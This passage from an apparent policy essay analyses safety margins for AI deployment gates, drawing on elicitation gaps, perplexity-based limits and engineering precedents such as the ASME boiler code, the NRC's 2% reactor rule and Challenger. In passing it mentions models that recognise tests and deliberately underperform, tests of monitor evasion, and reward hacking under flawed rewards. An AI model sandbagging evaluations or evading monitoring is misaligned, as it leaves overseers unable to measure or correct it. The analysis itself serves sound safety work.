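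The weakest assumption is that the errors are independent, because one cause can produce several of them. A rushed team may both prompt the model badly and choose poor tasks. A training breakthrough may speed up growth and also make better elicitation possible for models already on sale. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a small advance in elicitation could raise precursor and dangerous skills at the same time. If each pair of uncertainties in the example has a correlation of 0.5, the buffer rises from 77x to about 158x. If they are perfectly correlated, it returns to 270x, the product of all the bad cases.

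Nobody should adopt 77x as a standard, since most of the inputs are made up. The calculation is more useful for deciding which errors to work on. Eliminating sampling error would reduce the buffer only from 77x to 73x, whereas testing every 2x instead of every 4x would halve it. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the chance that the test measures the wrong thing, so a more realistic test would help much more than a longer one. A 6x buffer would not cover these errors, but a developer that finds 77x commercially impossible can reduce them.

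### Whether testing can set an upper bound

All of this arithmetic assumes that someone can put a number on the bad case. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can't provide one. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but if it fails, testers have no principled way to tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring it out. A model might also narrowly fail at every component of a dangerous task, then pick up the missing pieces from instructions and examples in a user's prompt. If they are right, any figure for the elicitation gap covers only known techniques, and a margin based on it could be too small by an unknown amount.

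The same paper gives the best reply, which is that testers can judge the risk of misuse if they are better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model, even if they don't know everything it could ever do. A developer can give testers advantages that attackers lack. Testers can use a version of the model without safety training, which won't refuse their requests, and can fine-tune it for the dangerous skill. If experts with those advantages can't get useful weapons help from the model, a novice using the public version probably can't either.

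This approach also makes the margin easier to size. Suppose the testers' advantages are worth 5x in effective compute, and public techniques improve by 5x before the next assessment. The two cancel out, so the margin for later techniques can be close to zero. If public techniques improve by 20x, the margin has to cover the remaining 4x.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle but thought in 2024 that existing evaluations fell well short of what it requires. For the argument to hold, the weights have to stay secure, because anyone who steals them can fine-tune the model too. The testers also have to match the attacker's skill, which is plausible for amateurs but doubtful for a government programme. Outside testers have not always had the advantages they need. According to a commentary on the 2024 release of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the UK's AI Safety Institute appeared to have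 had only shallow access to the model, while Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn down or switch off its safety filters.

The reply works much less well for some other dangers. If the concern is that a model could automate AI research, testers have no advantage over the people trying to get the most out of it, who are the developer's own staff, with full access, large computing budgets and every reason to succeed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, no ordinary margin would cover the possible later gain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are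 becoming harder to measure. It is even harder to bound what a model acting on its own could do, because it might use its abilities in ways that no tester has thought of.

The sceptics are right that no test can establish a model's maximum ability. But a gate for novice misuse of a well-guarded model needs only a bound on what novices can do with it before the next test, and good testers can give a usable estimate of that bound. The case for a margin of definite size is much weaker when attackers can download the weights or when the developer itself is the most capable user.

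### Choosing a unit

A useful unit would mean the same thing for weak and strong models, include every source of improvement, and be checkable by outsiders. No available unit meets all three conditions.

A margin in percentage points on a test is the easiest to check, but each point represents more progress as scores approach the top. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A 4-point margin would have been trivial in 2020, but by 2025 it was equivalent to about two years of progress.

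Months are easy to understand, but each month represents more progress when development speeds up. Effective compute fits the multiplicative arithmetic well, but developers have to estimate how much their training methods have improved, and that estimate now dominates the result. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training because better algorithms accounted for so much of their capability. An outsider who knew only the raw computation could infer little about how capable a model is.

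In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different unit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is the pretraining loss. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. These limits would restrict training rather than release. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, observes that Pachocki names no first limit. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can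 get*.

Perplexity is useful for stating a margin because scores don't cluster near a maximum as exam results do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also largely avoids the elicitation problem, because a base model predicts text without special prompting. But it avoids the problem by leaving out everything that elicitation and later training add.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply, Kaplan (2026) makes that objection using OpenAI's numbers. GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A margin requires an upper bound on capabilities. Kaplan, as quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound "but not an upper bound".

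His second objection is that developers could easily make the number look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could change the end of its training run to raise its measured loss and still sell an equally good product. Larsen and colleagues give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning. He considers this riskier because flawed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores by illegitimate means.

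The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity. Larsen and colleagues note that he acknowledges perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining and is disconnected from evaluations a developer can act on. They think even a simple perplexity limit would be worth having, although other ways of slowing development would be better. Ivanov estimates that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open models apply elsewhere.

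One problem with perplexity as a unit for margins, though, is that a margin of the same size can last for very different lengths of time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A margin of 0.05 would have lasted more than two years at the old rate, but would last about four months at the new one.

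Comparing companies is also difficult, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A margin of 0.05 is therefore two-thirds of Anthropic's progress over that period but only about a fifth of OpenAI's. A shared set of test data would fix much of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily. Evaluators still could not learn from it which loss corresponds to a dangerous skill. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

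Kaplan would rather measure finished models, using an index such as Epoch's, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index score includes the gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can't easily lower it without making its product worse or lying. But it reintroduces the elicitation problem. On Anthropic's chart, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. This difference in set-up could account for some or all of the 3-point gap.

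For a deployment gate, the score on the test that triggers action is probably still the unit with the fewest hidden conversions, provided the developer also measures the parts of the margin in that unit. To measure the elicitation gap, the developer can test the same model twice, once with its routine methods and once with the best methods it can find, and publish the difference. In the invented example, if the routine score were 15 points too low and sampling error could lower it by another 9, the margin would have to be 24 points before any allowance for growth, so the company's 20 would be too few.

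## What engineering and risk regulation show about margins

Engineers have set safety margins for far longer than AI developers have. They stated many of these margins openly and later reduced some. Engineering codes and regulations therefore provide more evidence than AI's short history about what happens when a stated margin becomes expensive.

### What a safety factor measures

A safety factor is capacity divided by expected load. A steel bolt that breaks at 100 kilonewtons (kN) and has to hold 50 kN has a safety factor of 2. The margin of safety is the spare capacity as a fraction of the load, or capacity ÷ load − 1. For this bolt it is 1, or 100%.

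Aerospace engineers usually multiply the expected load by the required safety factor before comparing it with the part's strength. With a required factor of 1.4, the same bolt's margin of safety is 100 ÷ (1.4 × 50) − 1, or about 43%. A part with "zero margin" in their reports can still hold 1.4 times its expected load.

A single factor doesn't show which uncertainties it covers. Many structural codes therefore use partial factors, which raise the loads and lower the strength separately. European building standards recommend multiplying permanent loads, such as a structure's own weight, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people or furniture, by 1.5. They also recommend dividing a bolt's strength by 1.25. If 20 of the 50 kN are permanent and 30 are variable, the engineer designs for

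1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 30 = 72 kN

and needs a bolt with a nominal strength of 72 × 1.25 = 90 kN. The overall factor is 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8. If the whole load were permanent, a factor of about 1.7 would do, because a structure's own weight is easier to predict than a crowd's.

Some caution stays hidden even here. The nominal strength is normally a value that about 95% of bolts exceed. If the standard deviation of bolt strength is 10% of the average, the average bolt breaks at about 108 kN, so its actual safety factor is nearly 2.2 rather than the stated 1.8. Only readers who know the convention, such as engineers, can work this out.

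None of these factors gives the chance of failure, which also depends on how much the load and the capacity vary. The reliability index includes that variation:

reliability index = (average capacity − average load) ÷ √(standard deviation of capacity² + standard deviation of load²)

The index counts how many standard deviations separate the average situation from failure. Two bolts with the same safety factor can have very different indices:

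| | Well-understood bolt | Poorly understood bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Average capacity and load | 100 kN and 50 kN | 100 kN and 50 kN |
| Safety factor | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of capacity | 6 kN | 15 kN |
| Standard deviation of load | 8 kN | 20 kN |
| Reliability index | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 | 50 ÷ 25 = 2 |
| Chance of failure | about 1 in 3.5 million | about 1 in 44 |

The last row assumes that load and capacity are independent and follow normal distributions. The "1 in 3.5 million" figure is unreliable because engineers rarely know the extremes of a distribution that well, but the comparison between the bolts still holds. To match the first bolt's index, the second would need an average capacity of 175 kN, which is a safety factor of 3.5.

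The most dangerous equipment doesn't always have the largest safety factor. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare compare two codes from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which use a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The boilers need the larger factor because the code requires fewer quality checks on them.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented AI gate, with its cut-off at 60% and its danger point at 80%. Suppose the test is right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The index is then 20 ÷ 10 = 2, and about 1 in 44 models at the danger point would score below the cut-off. If the standard deviation is 20 points, about 1 in 6 would. Two companies could publish the same 20-point margin but let through very different shares of dangerous models, so readers also need an estimate of the test's error.

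### The pressure-vessel code

ASME published the first edition of its boiler code in 1914, after a long series of boiler explosions. The code limits the stress a designer may put on the steel. One limit is the steel's tensile strength (the stress at which it breaks) divided by a design factor. For about half a century, that factor was 4 for ordinary pressure vessels.

The Welding Research Council's *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (September 1998) set out the technical case for a design margin of 3.5. ASME first introduced the change through two "code cases", optional rules that manufacturers can adopt before the main text changes, and then put 3.5 into the code itself from 1 July 1999. For a steel that breaks at 490 megapascals, the allowable stress rose 14%, from 122.5 to 140 megapascals, so a vessel's wall could be about 12.5% thinner.

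The Council's researchers reviewed burst tests, failure data, welding and inspection methods, and other countries' codes. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), a summary of ASME's article on the change, lists among the reasons better steelmaking, welding and inspection, and a better understanding of how steel resists cracking. ASME kept the required factor of 1.5 against yielding, the point at which steel deforms permanently, and the limits for steel that slowly stretches at high temperatures.

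ASME probably had a commercial motive too. In DK44's forum thread *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, one engineer writes that ASME made the change to bring its code closer to European codes, because its vessels were much thicker than comparable European ones. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence, but the two sets of rules were rivals, and ASME (2006) later sponsored two papers answering a European Commission study that had compared them. Better evidence and commercial pressure both favoured a lower factor, so it is hard to know whether the evidence alone would have been enough.

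The factor's earlier fall from 5 to 4 is less well documented than the step to 3.5, and contributors to the same thread disagree about the reason for it. One thinks that ASME wanted to save steel during the Second World War. Another replies that the 1943 edition still used 5 for several materials, and traces the 4 to a separate code from 1934 that merged with ASME's in the early 1950s.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2017) compared the 1992 and 2015 editions of the code to assess whether the newer one, with its lower factor, was at least as safe. US rules for liquefied natural gas plants still referred to the 1992 edition, and the pipeline regulator could adopt a newer one only if it met that condition. By 2015, ASME had also reduced the factor for vessels under its alternative rules, which require more analysis, from 3 to 2.4, and lowered the water-pressure test for ordinary vessels from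 1.5 to 1.3 times the maximum working pressure.

The laboratory judged the two editions equivalent in safety, although the gap between working stress and breaking stress shrank. The unchanged limit on yielding still left a margin of at least 1.5 against collapse, and stricter toughness rules made up for the extra stress on any crack. The laboratory compared the rules rather than accident rates, and its conclusion depends on the engineering judgement that collapse and cracking are the failures that matter and that the other rules control them.

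The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Section's *Permitted Stress Values for Boiler and Pressure Vessel Calculations* records the state board's worry that owners of existing vessels would use the new factor to justify higher pressures or walls that had worn thin. In March 2007 the board unanimously reaffirmed that calculations for a vessel could not use a higher stress than the code had allowed when the vessel was built. The rule makes sense because better steelmaking in the 1990s did not strengthen tanks built in the 1960s. ASME had stated its reasons for the cut, so people could see where those reasons didn't apply.

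### The reactor rule and its missing reason

If a large coolant pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor, emergency cooling has to stop the fuel from overheating. From 1974, US operators who used the standard method to analyse such an accident had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. The rule's stated reason for the extra 2% was "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error".

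Operators calculate a reactor's power from the temperature and flow of the water in its steam plant. Traditionally they inferred the flow from the drop in pressure across a narrowed section of pipe. By the late 1990s they could buy more accurate meters, which time pulses of sound through the water. The Comanche Peak plant in Texas used these meters to get an exemption from the 102% rule, and the regulator expected other plants to ask for the same.

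The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) made the exemption a general option from 31 July of that year. An operator could assume less than 102%, but not less than 100%, if it demonstrated that the lower figure covered the error in its own power measurement.

Under the old rule, the operator of a reactor licensed to produce 3,000 megawatts of heat analysed an accident at 3,060 megawatts. If a new meter is accurate to 0.5%, the same analysis supports a licensed power of 3,060 ÷ 1.005, or about 3,045 megawatts, an increase of 1.5%. The industry calls this a measurement uncertainty recapture power uprate. The operator can sell more electricity, and the assumed accident is no worse than before.

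The operator still had to apply for a licence change and justify the smaller error before increasing power. In later guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added that all the plant's accident analyses had to be up to date before the increase took effect. If the new meter stopped working, the operator would have to go back to a less accurate measurement and might have to reduce power to restore the margin.

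Before the Commission cut the 2%, its staff tried to find out where the number had come from. They searched the record of the hearings from the early 1970s and found no calculation behind it. The words "such uncertainties as" suggested that the 2% might cover more than instrument error. An earlier draft had mentioned only instrument error, and nobody could tell when or why the wording had changed.

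The Commission then asked the public whether the margin had any other purpose. Four utilities, the industry's trade association and a manufacturer of the new flow meters sent comments, and all six supported the change. Only the trade association and the manufacturer answered the specific questions, and neither named another purpose. The Commission concluded that the 2% had been for measurement error alone and deleted the vague words from the rule. It may well have been right, but the original rule had given the size of the margin and only part of the reason for it, and 26 years later the evidence about the rest came from organisations that wanted the margin reduced.

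The Commission also relied on other cautious assumptions in the standard method. It estimated that a 1% change in power altered the peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by about 15°F, so the full 2% margin accounted for about 30°F. Research since 1974 suggested that other assumptions had added hundreds of degrees to the predicted temperature. The small visible margin was easier to give up because the method also contained larger, less visible ones. This argument is fair when experiments have measured the other margins, as they had here, but a regulator who applied it to each margin in turn would eventually have none left.

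The Commission seems to have recognised this danger. The trade association proposed that if a plant's measurement error turned out to exceed 2%, the caution in other assumptions could be used to offset it. The Commission refused to let operators apply the method "piecemeal". They could correct the problem, for example by running at lower power, or switch to a full best-estimate analysis that accounted for every uncertainty. The Commission also admitted that overall safety margins might fall when plants increased their power, "albeit probably only slightly".

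These two cases show that stated margins can last for decades. The factor of 4 lasted about 50 years and the 2% lasted 26. The cases are weaker evidence that stated margins last longer than hidden ones, because nobody has tracked comparable hidden margins over the same period.

### Challenger and the "safety factor of three"

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. The rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters had let hot gas escape. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix about how NASA judged risk.

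On an earlier Space Shuttle flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep, so officials wrote that there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares this with a bridge in which a beam cracks one-third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the design has failed, because the engineers intended no cracks.

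A real safety factor compares capacity with a load that engineers expect and understand, but NASA's officials had divided capacity by the damage they happened to have seen. The designers had allowed for no erosion, nobody fully understood its cause, and its depth varied from flight to flight. The officials had a mathematical model of erosion, but Feynman points out that it was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value. That scatter alone would cut the factor from 3 to 1.5. Gas had also blown past some rings that had eroded little or not at all, so depth of erosion wasn't a complete measure of the danger.

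AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose a released model helps someone with a third of the steps towards a weapon, although its safeguards should have prevented any help. The safeguards have failed, and nobody knows how many steps the model will help the next user with, so the company would be wrong to call this a safety factor of three.

Feynman's account of the shuttle's main engines is less famous and more relevant to stated margins, because here NASA had a genuine one. It had apparently adopted a rule from civil aviation, that an engine could fly for a given time only if two sample engines had each run for twice that time without failure. The factor of 2 was explicit. Over the years it disappeared in several steps:

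- NASA applied the rule to individual components instead of whole engines, because mechanics replaced major parts so often.
- Inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials then set the limit for all such blades at 1,375 seconds. Half of that time, in the spirit of the original rule, would have been under 700.
- When someone objected that the factor of 2 was gone, the reply was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. Two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.
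- Finally, officials stopped counting a crack as a failure. Only a completely broken blade would count, and by that definition no engine had failed.

NASA's engine rule is evidence that visibility alone doesn't keep a stated margin safe. NASA never had to announce that it was reducing the factor from 2 to 1, because it could change what counted as a sample or a failure instead. But the minutes of its flight reviews recorded the arguments for accepting each risk, which helped Feynman reconstruct how the standards had slipped. The main difference from pressure vessels and reactors seems to be who could change the rule. A manufacturer couldn't rewrite ASME's code before its next delivery, whereas NASA set the engine rule and also needed the engines to fly.

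### Normalised deviance and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered the best-known explanation of the O-ring decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, first saw erosion in flight in 1981. They hadn't expected it, so they investigated, found reasons to think it was tolerable, and decided how much they would accept. When later flights showed more erosion, they went through the same process and accepted more. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision followed the official procedures and looked reasonable in light of the one before, and the people involved didn't believe they were gambling.

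Critics think this account is too kind to the managers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan emphasized culture where she should have emphasized power. Events the night before the launch support him. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching in the cold weather, NASA officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers after one of the managers was told to put on his "management hat". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident also found that management had never recommended redesigning the joint or called for grounding the fleet until it was fixed. The board that selected Thiokol in 1973 had been concerned mainly with cost, and chose the company even though it ranked last of four bidders on design and development.

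Both explanations can be partly right. Years of gradual acceptance could have made the risk look ordinary to most people, and managers could then have used their authority against the few who still objected. Vaughan's explanation is more worrying for AI companies because it requires no bad faith. Staff who sincerely want a safe release could still move a cut-off a little each time a model comes close to it, and find good technical reasons every time. It would help to give someone who has no launch date to meet the power to refuse changes to the cut-off.

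### The dispute over conservative risk assessment

Structural engineers generally know that caution is built into their codes, but in health regulation, critics complain that decision-makers often don't know how much caution is built into the numbers they receive.

Regulators estimating the cancer risk from a chemical often have only experiments on animals at high doses. To extrapolate to people at low doses, they have to make assumptions, and they traditionally made cautious ones. They might take the upper end of the statistical range for the chemical's potency, assume that even tiny doses do some harm, and imagine a person exposed continuously for 70 years. Each assumption is defensible by itself, but multiplied together, like the bad cases in the buffer calculation, they can give a figure far above any realistic risk. The official who receives the estimate sees only that final figure.

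Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) criticized this practice in *The Perils of Prudence*. They wrote that if one set of assumptions gives a risk of 1 cancer in 100,000 people and another gives 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the second, even if it was much less likely to be accurate. Hidden caution distorts how regulators use their limited money and attention, so it doesn't necessarily make people safer.

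Suppose scientists know chemical A well and are confident that it causes 10 deaths a year, or 15 at most. Chemical B, which they know poorly, probably causes 2 deaths a year, but there is a 4% chance that it causes 50. A regulator who sees only the worst cases, 15 and 50, will regulate B first, even though A's expected toll is 10 deaths a year and B's is about 4. The economist W. Kip Viscusi similarly argues in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that policies based on conservative risk assessments can make some market failures worse.

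The main reply came from Adam Finkel, a risk assessor who became director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. He and others argued that many supposedly conservative estimates weren't. People differ in how susceptible they are to a chemical, so an estimate that is cautious for the average person may be too low for a sensitive one. Standard assessments also tended to leave out some sources of risk, such as untested substances and combinations of chemicals that do more harm together. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, he suggests that Congress may be wrong to think that risk experts are overcautious.

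Another reply is statistical. When the worst outcomes are rare and enormous, a "conservative" estimate can be well below the average. If chemical B had a 4% chance of causing 1,000 deaths instead of 50, its average would be about 42 deaths a year, four times A's, so the regulator should start with B after all. An estimate at the 95th percentile would still be only 2, because the disaster lies in the top 4%. AI developers who worry about catastrophes often face risks of this kind.

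Past revisions give some support to Nichols and Zeckhauser. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, a Resources magazine article written not long after the US Environmental Protection Agency decided in September 1988 to revise its guidelines, notes that every re-evaluation proposed by then had lowered the estimated risk, generally by about a factor of 10. The chemicals included arsenic, dioxin and a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. If the original estimates had been unbiased, some should have gone up. But the choice of what to re-evaluate may not have been neutral. A company has a strong reason to finance new research on a chemical when strict limits are costing it money, and much less reason to find out whether a lenient limit is too lenient.

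Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to examine the agency's methods. The council's report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), advised the agency to keep its default assumptions, but to explain the scientific basis for each one and state what evidence would justify departing from it. It also advised the agency to describe the uncertainty to decision-makers along with its estimate, and to keep uncertainty separate from real differences between people.

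The Council's committee disagreed about how much caution the defaults should contain. Finkel, a member, defended "plausible conservatism" in one appendix, and two other members argued in another for relying more fully on the available science. But the committee did agree on disclosure, which supports making margins visible, since people who want very different amounts of caution can still want to see how much there is.

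Finkel's argument also implies that making a margin visible could make it easier to cut. Once a company has published 80% as its best estimate of the danger point and 20 points as caution, the 20 points look safe to give up. But if the best estimate leaves something out, such as attackers who combine two models, some of those points may be covering the omission. A company that separates its margin from its best estimate therefore has to be candid about what the estimate leaves out.

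### What carries over to AI evaluations

The reactor rule is the closest match to a deployment gate, because its 2% was an allowance for measurement error. A developer could similarly keep a default margin of 20 points, with 15 for weak elicitation and 5 for sampling error, and accept a smaller margin when its testers demonstrate smaller errors. If the testers later lost the access or tools that had improved their elicitation, the margin would go back to 20 points. Indiana's decision suggests a further condition, that evidence from one model's tests shouldn't reduce the margin for a model that was given older, weaker tests.

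Demonstrating the smaller error is the difficult part, because testers can check a model's score only against another round of elicitation. Engineers, by contrast, can check a flow meter against a flow measured another way.

The loads are also harder to know. The owner of a pressure vessel sets a maximum working pressure, and safety valves stop the pressure from rising far above it. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ordinary vessels must have protection that limits the pressure to 1.21 times that maximum, even in a fire. A company that runs a model on its own computers has a partial equivalent, since it can watch how people use the model and cut off access. Once the weights are public, it can do neither for people who run their own copies.

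Engineers have also had many failures to learn from. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) describes how designers and operators of pressure vessels made progress for decades largely by learning from their own and other people's accidents. They could also burst vessels deliberately in tests. Even for rockets, Feynman cited a safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes their gates are supposed to prevent, and they can't build one by causing catastrophes on purpose.

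A run of safe releases is weak evidence of a wide safety margin. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. With 95% confidence, that record could rule out only a failure rate above about 12% per flight, while NASA's management was claiming 1 in 100,000. At the same confidence level, a developer with ten harmless releases can rule out only a failure rate above about 26% per release. Developers can learn more from small incidents and near misses if they treat them as warnings that something is wrong, as Feynman thought NASA should have treated the eroded O-rings.

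AI companies also have nothing quite like a code committee. ASME relies on volunteers nominated by others for their expertise, and the front matter of its *Rules for Construction of Pressure Vessels* (2015) describes a committee balanced among "competent and concerned interests". Those interests include companies that would like cheaper vessels, so the committee still faces commercial pressure. But a manufacturer that wants a lower factor has to persuade people who don't share its deadlines, and if it succeeds, its competitors get the lower factor too. An AI company can lower its own cut-off without anyone else's agreement and keep the advantage for itself. Unlike most of the other differences, this one could be fixed, because governments or the industry could set up such a committee.

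The hardest difference to deal with is that AI developers face adversaries. The reliability index treats the load as random, which is reasonable for snow on a roof, but many attackers may be deliberately looking for weaknesses in an AI system. In the example of the poorly understood bolt, suppose the load is an attacker's skill, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The strongest of a thousand attackers would then have a skill of about 115, more than the bolt's average capacity of 100. If that attacker publishes the method, the other 999 can use it too. A margin against misuse has to start from the strongest attacker that the gate covers, because a safety factor based on the average attacker would overstate safety.

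The model itself may be a kind of adversary if it recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Engineers have no standard allowance for such behaviour, because a bolt can't detect a test and change how much weight it holds.

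## Why hidden margins may shrink under commercial pressure

The pressure-vessel factor and the reactor rule's 2% both shrank in public, on a known date and for a stated reason. A hidden margin can shrink without either. The argument that commercial pressure will make it shrink has five steps:

1. People in the company know or suspect that a cut-off contains slack.
2. A model that crosses the cut-off costs the company something straight away.
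3. The model itself seems harmless.
4. Moving the cut-off therefore looks like correcting an error.
5. Outsiders can't tell such a correction from a loss of caution.

Like Vaughan's account of Challenger, the argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. But every step is open to objection.

### Objections to each step

A hidden margin might last because nobody knows it is there to cut. In Anthropic's 2023 test for self-replication, much of the caution came from allowing ten tries. An employee looking for a margin to reduce would probably have targeted the pass mark, which the company called "conservative", and left the number of tries alone. A published margin lacks this protection because everyone knows how large it is and can push to reduce it.

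People may still remove a safety margin they don't know about, though. Someone who doesn't realise that retries add caution may cut them to save computing time. Two teams may also rely on the same margin to justify separate changes. Under the 2023 rule, a model that succeeds on 10% of its tries has about a 77% chance of triggering the gate. Suppose one team raises the pass mark from three tasks out of five to four, because the ten tries already make the test strict. The chance falls to 43%. If another team instead halves the number of tries, because the pass mark is already conservative, the chance falls to 33%. If both teams make their changes without consulting each other, it falls to 9%.

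A company that already has the required safeguards loses little by admitting that its model has crossed a cut-off. Moving a cut-off is also risky, since staff may object and journalists may notice. If the argument is right, margins should shrink mainly where crossing a cut-off would force a company to delay a release or restrict access.

The claim that the model seems harmless is stronger than it looks, because a working margin is designed to raise alarms about models that seem harmless. In the invented example, every model that scores between 60% and 80% triggers the gate, and none of them is dangerous if the experts' estimate and the scores are right. Each alarm then looks like evidence that the cut-off is too strict, even though the margin exists in case the estimate or the score is wrong. But some models do look worrying, and companies don't always give themselves the benefit of the doubt,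 as Anthropic showed with Claude Opus 4.

Moving a cut-off may also correct a real error. Developers set many cut-offs before they have seen a model that comes close, so some are bound to be too strict. But as with the re-evaluated chemicals, companies look harder for cut-offs that are too strict than for ones that are too lenient, because crossing a cut-off starts a review and staying under a lenient one doesn't.

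Suppose a company has ten cut-offs, five of them 10 points too strict and five 10 points too lenient, so that the errors cancel out. Harmless models trigger the strict ones, and honest reviewers correct all five, but nobody re-examines the lenient ones. The ten cut-offs are now 5 points too lenient on average, even though every correction was right.

Finally, Anthropic's system cards, the long reports it publishes with new models, give many cut-offs as numbers, so readers can often compare one card with the next and see whether a cut-off has moved. But the cards rarely include a best estimate of the danger point, without which readers can't tell how much margin is left.

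### A toy model of erosion

In an invented example, a company puts the danger point at 80% and its cut-off at 70%, which gives it a hidden margin of 10 points. At each contested release, where a model crosses or comes close to the cut-off, the company gives up 30% of the remaining margin. After *n* contested releases the margin is 10 × 0.7ⁿ points.

Like the earlier reliability example, the last column assumes that the test is right on average and that its error has a standard deviation of 10 points.

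| Contested releases | Margin left | Cut-off | Chance that a model at the danger point passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 70% | 16% |
| 1 | 7 points | 73% | 24% |
| 2 | 4.9 points | 75.1% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.4 points | 76.6% | 37% |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 77.6% | 41% |
| 5 | 1.7 points | 78.3% | 43% |

No single change is larger than 3 points, and the last is less than 1 point. Someone who reviewed only the latest change would find little to object to.

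The result depends a lot on the loss rate, which nobody has measured. After five contested releases, 5.9 points would be left at a loss rate of 10% per release, but only 0.3 at 50%. The model also leaves out any caution the company adds. If new evidence led the company to add back 1 point after every contested release, the margin would be about 4.5 points after five releases and would settle at 3.3. If it added back 3 points each time, the margin would stay at 10. Evidence of cuts alone therefore doesn't show that the margin is shrinking, because the company may be adding caution elsewhere.

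### The "overly conservative" clause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic described how it might replace a test after a model triggered it. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause training and investigate. It might conclude that the test was "overly conservative", which it defined as having a buffer larger than 6x. If it also confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, it would build new tests and update the policy before resuming training.

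This was fairly good protection against the margin shrinking unnoticed. Anthropic had to stop first, there was a numerical standard for "overly conservative", and the board had to approve the policy update. The policy also covered the opposite error, in which a released model turned out to be able to pass tests it had earlier failed. Anthropic would then stop offering the model to new customers and check for serious risks.

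The standard was the weak point because no one had published a conversion from test scores to effective compute, so outsiders couldn't check whether a buffer was larger than 6x. A reviewer who thought the model was harmless could easily conclude that the buffer had been too large, and a colleague who disagreed would have had trouble showing that it wasn't.

Anthropic has recorded no use of the clause in its update log, but it has recorded a related episode. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the wording required an update. Anthropic thought the new tests were stronger, which may well be true, since the old tasks were explicitly placeholders. There is also no sign in the log that a model had triggered the old tasks.

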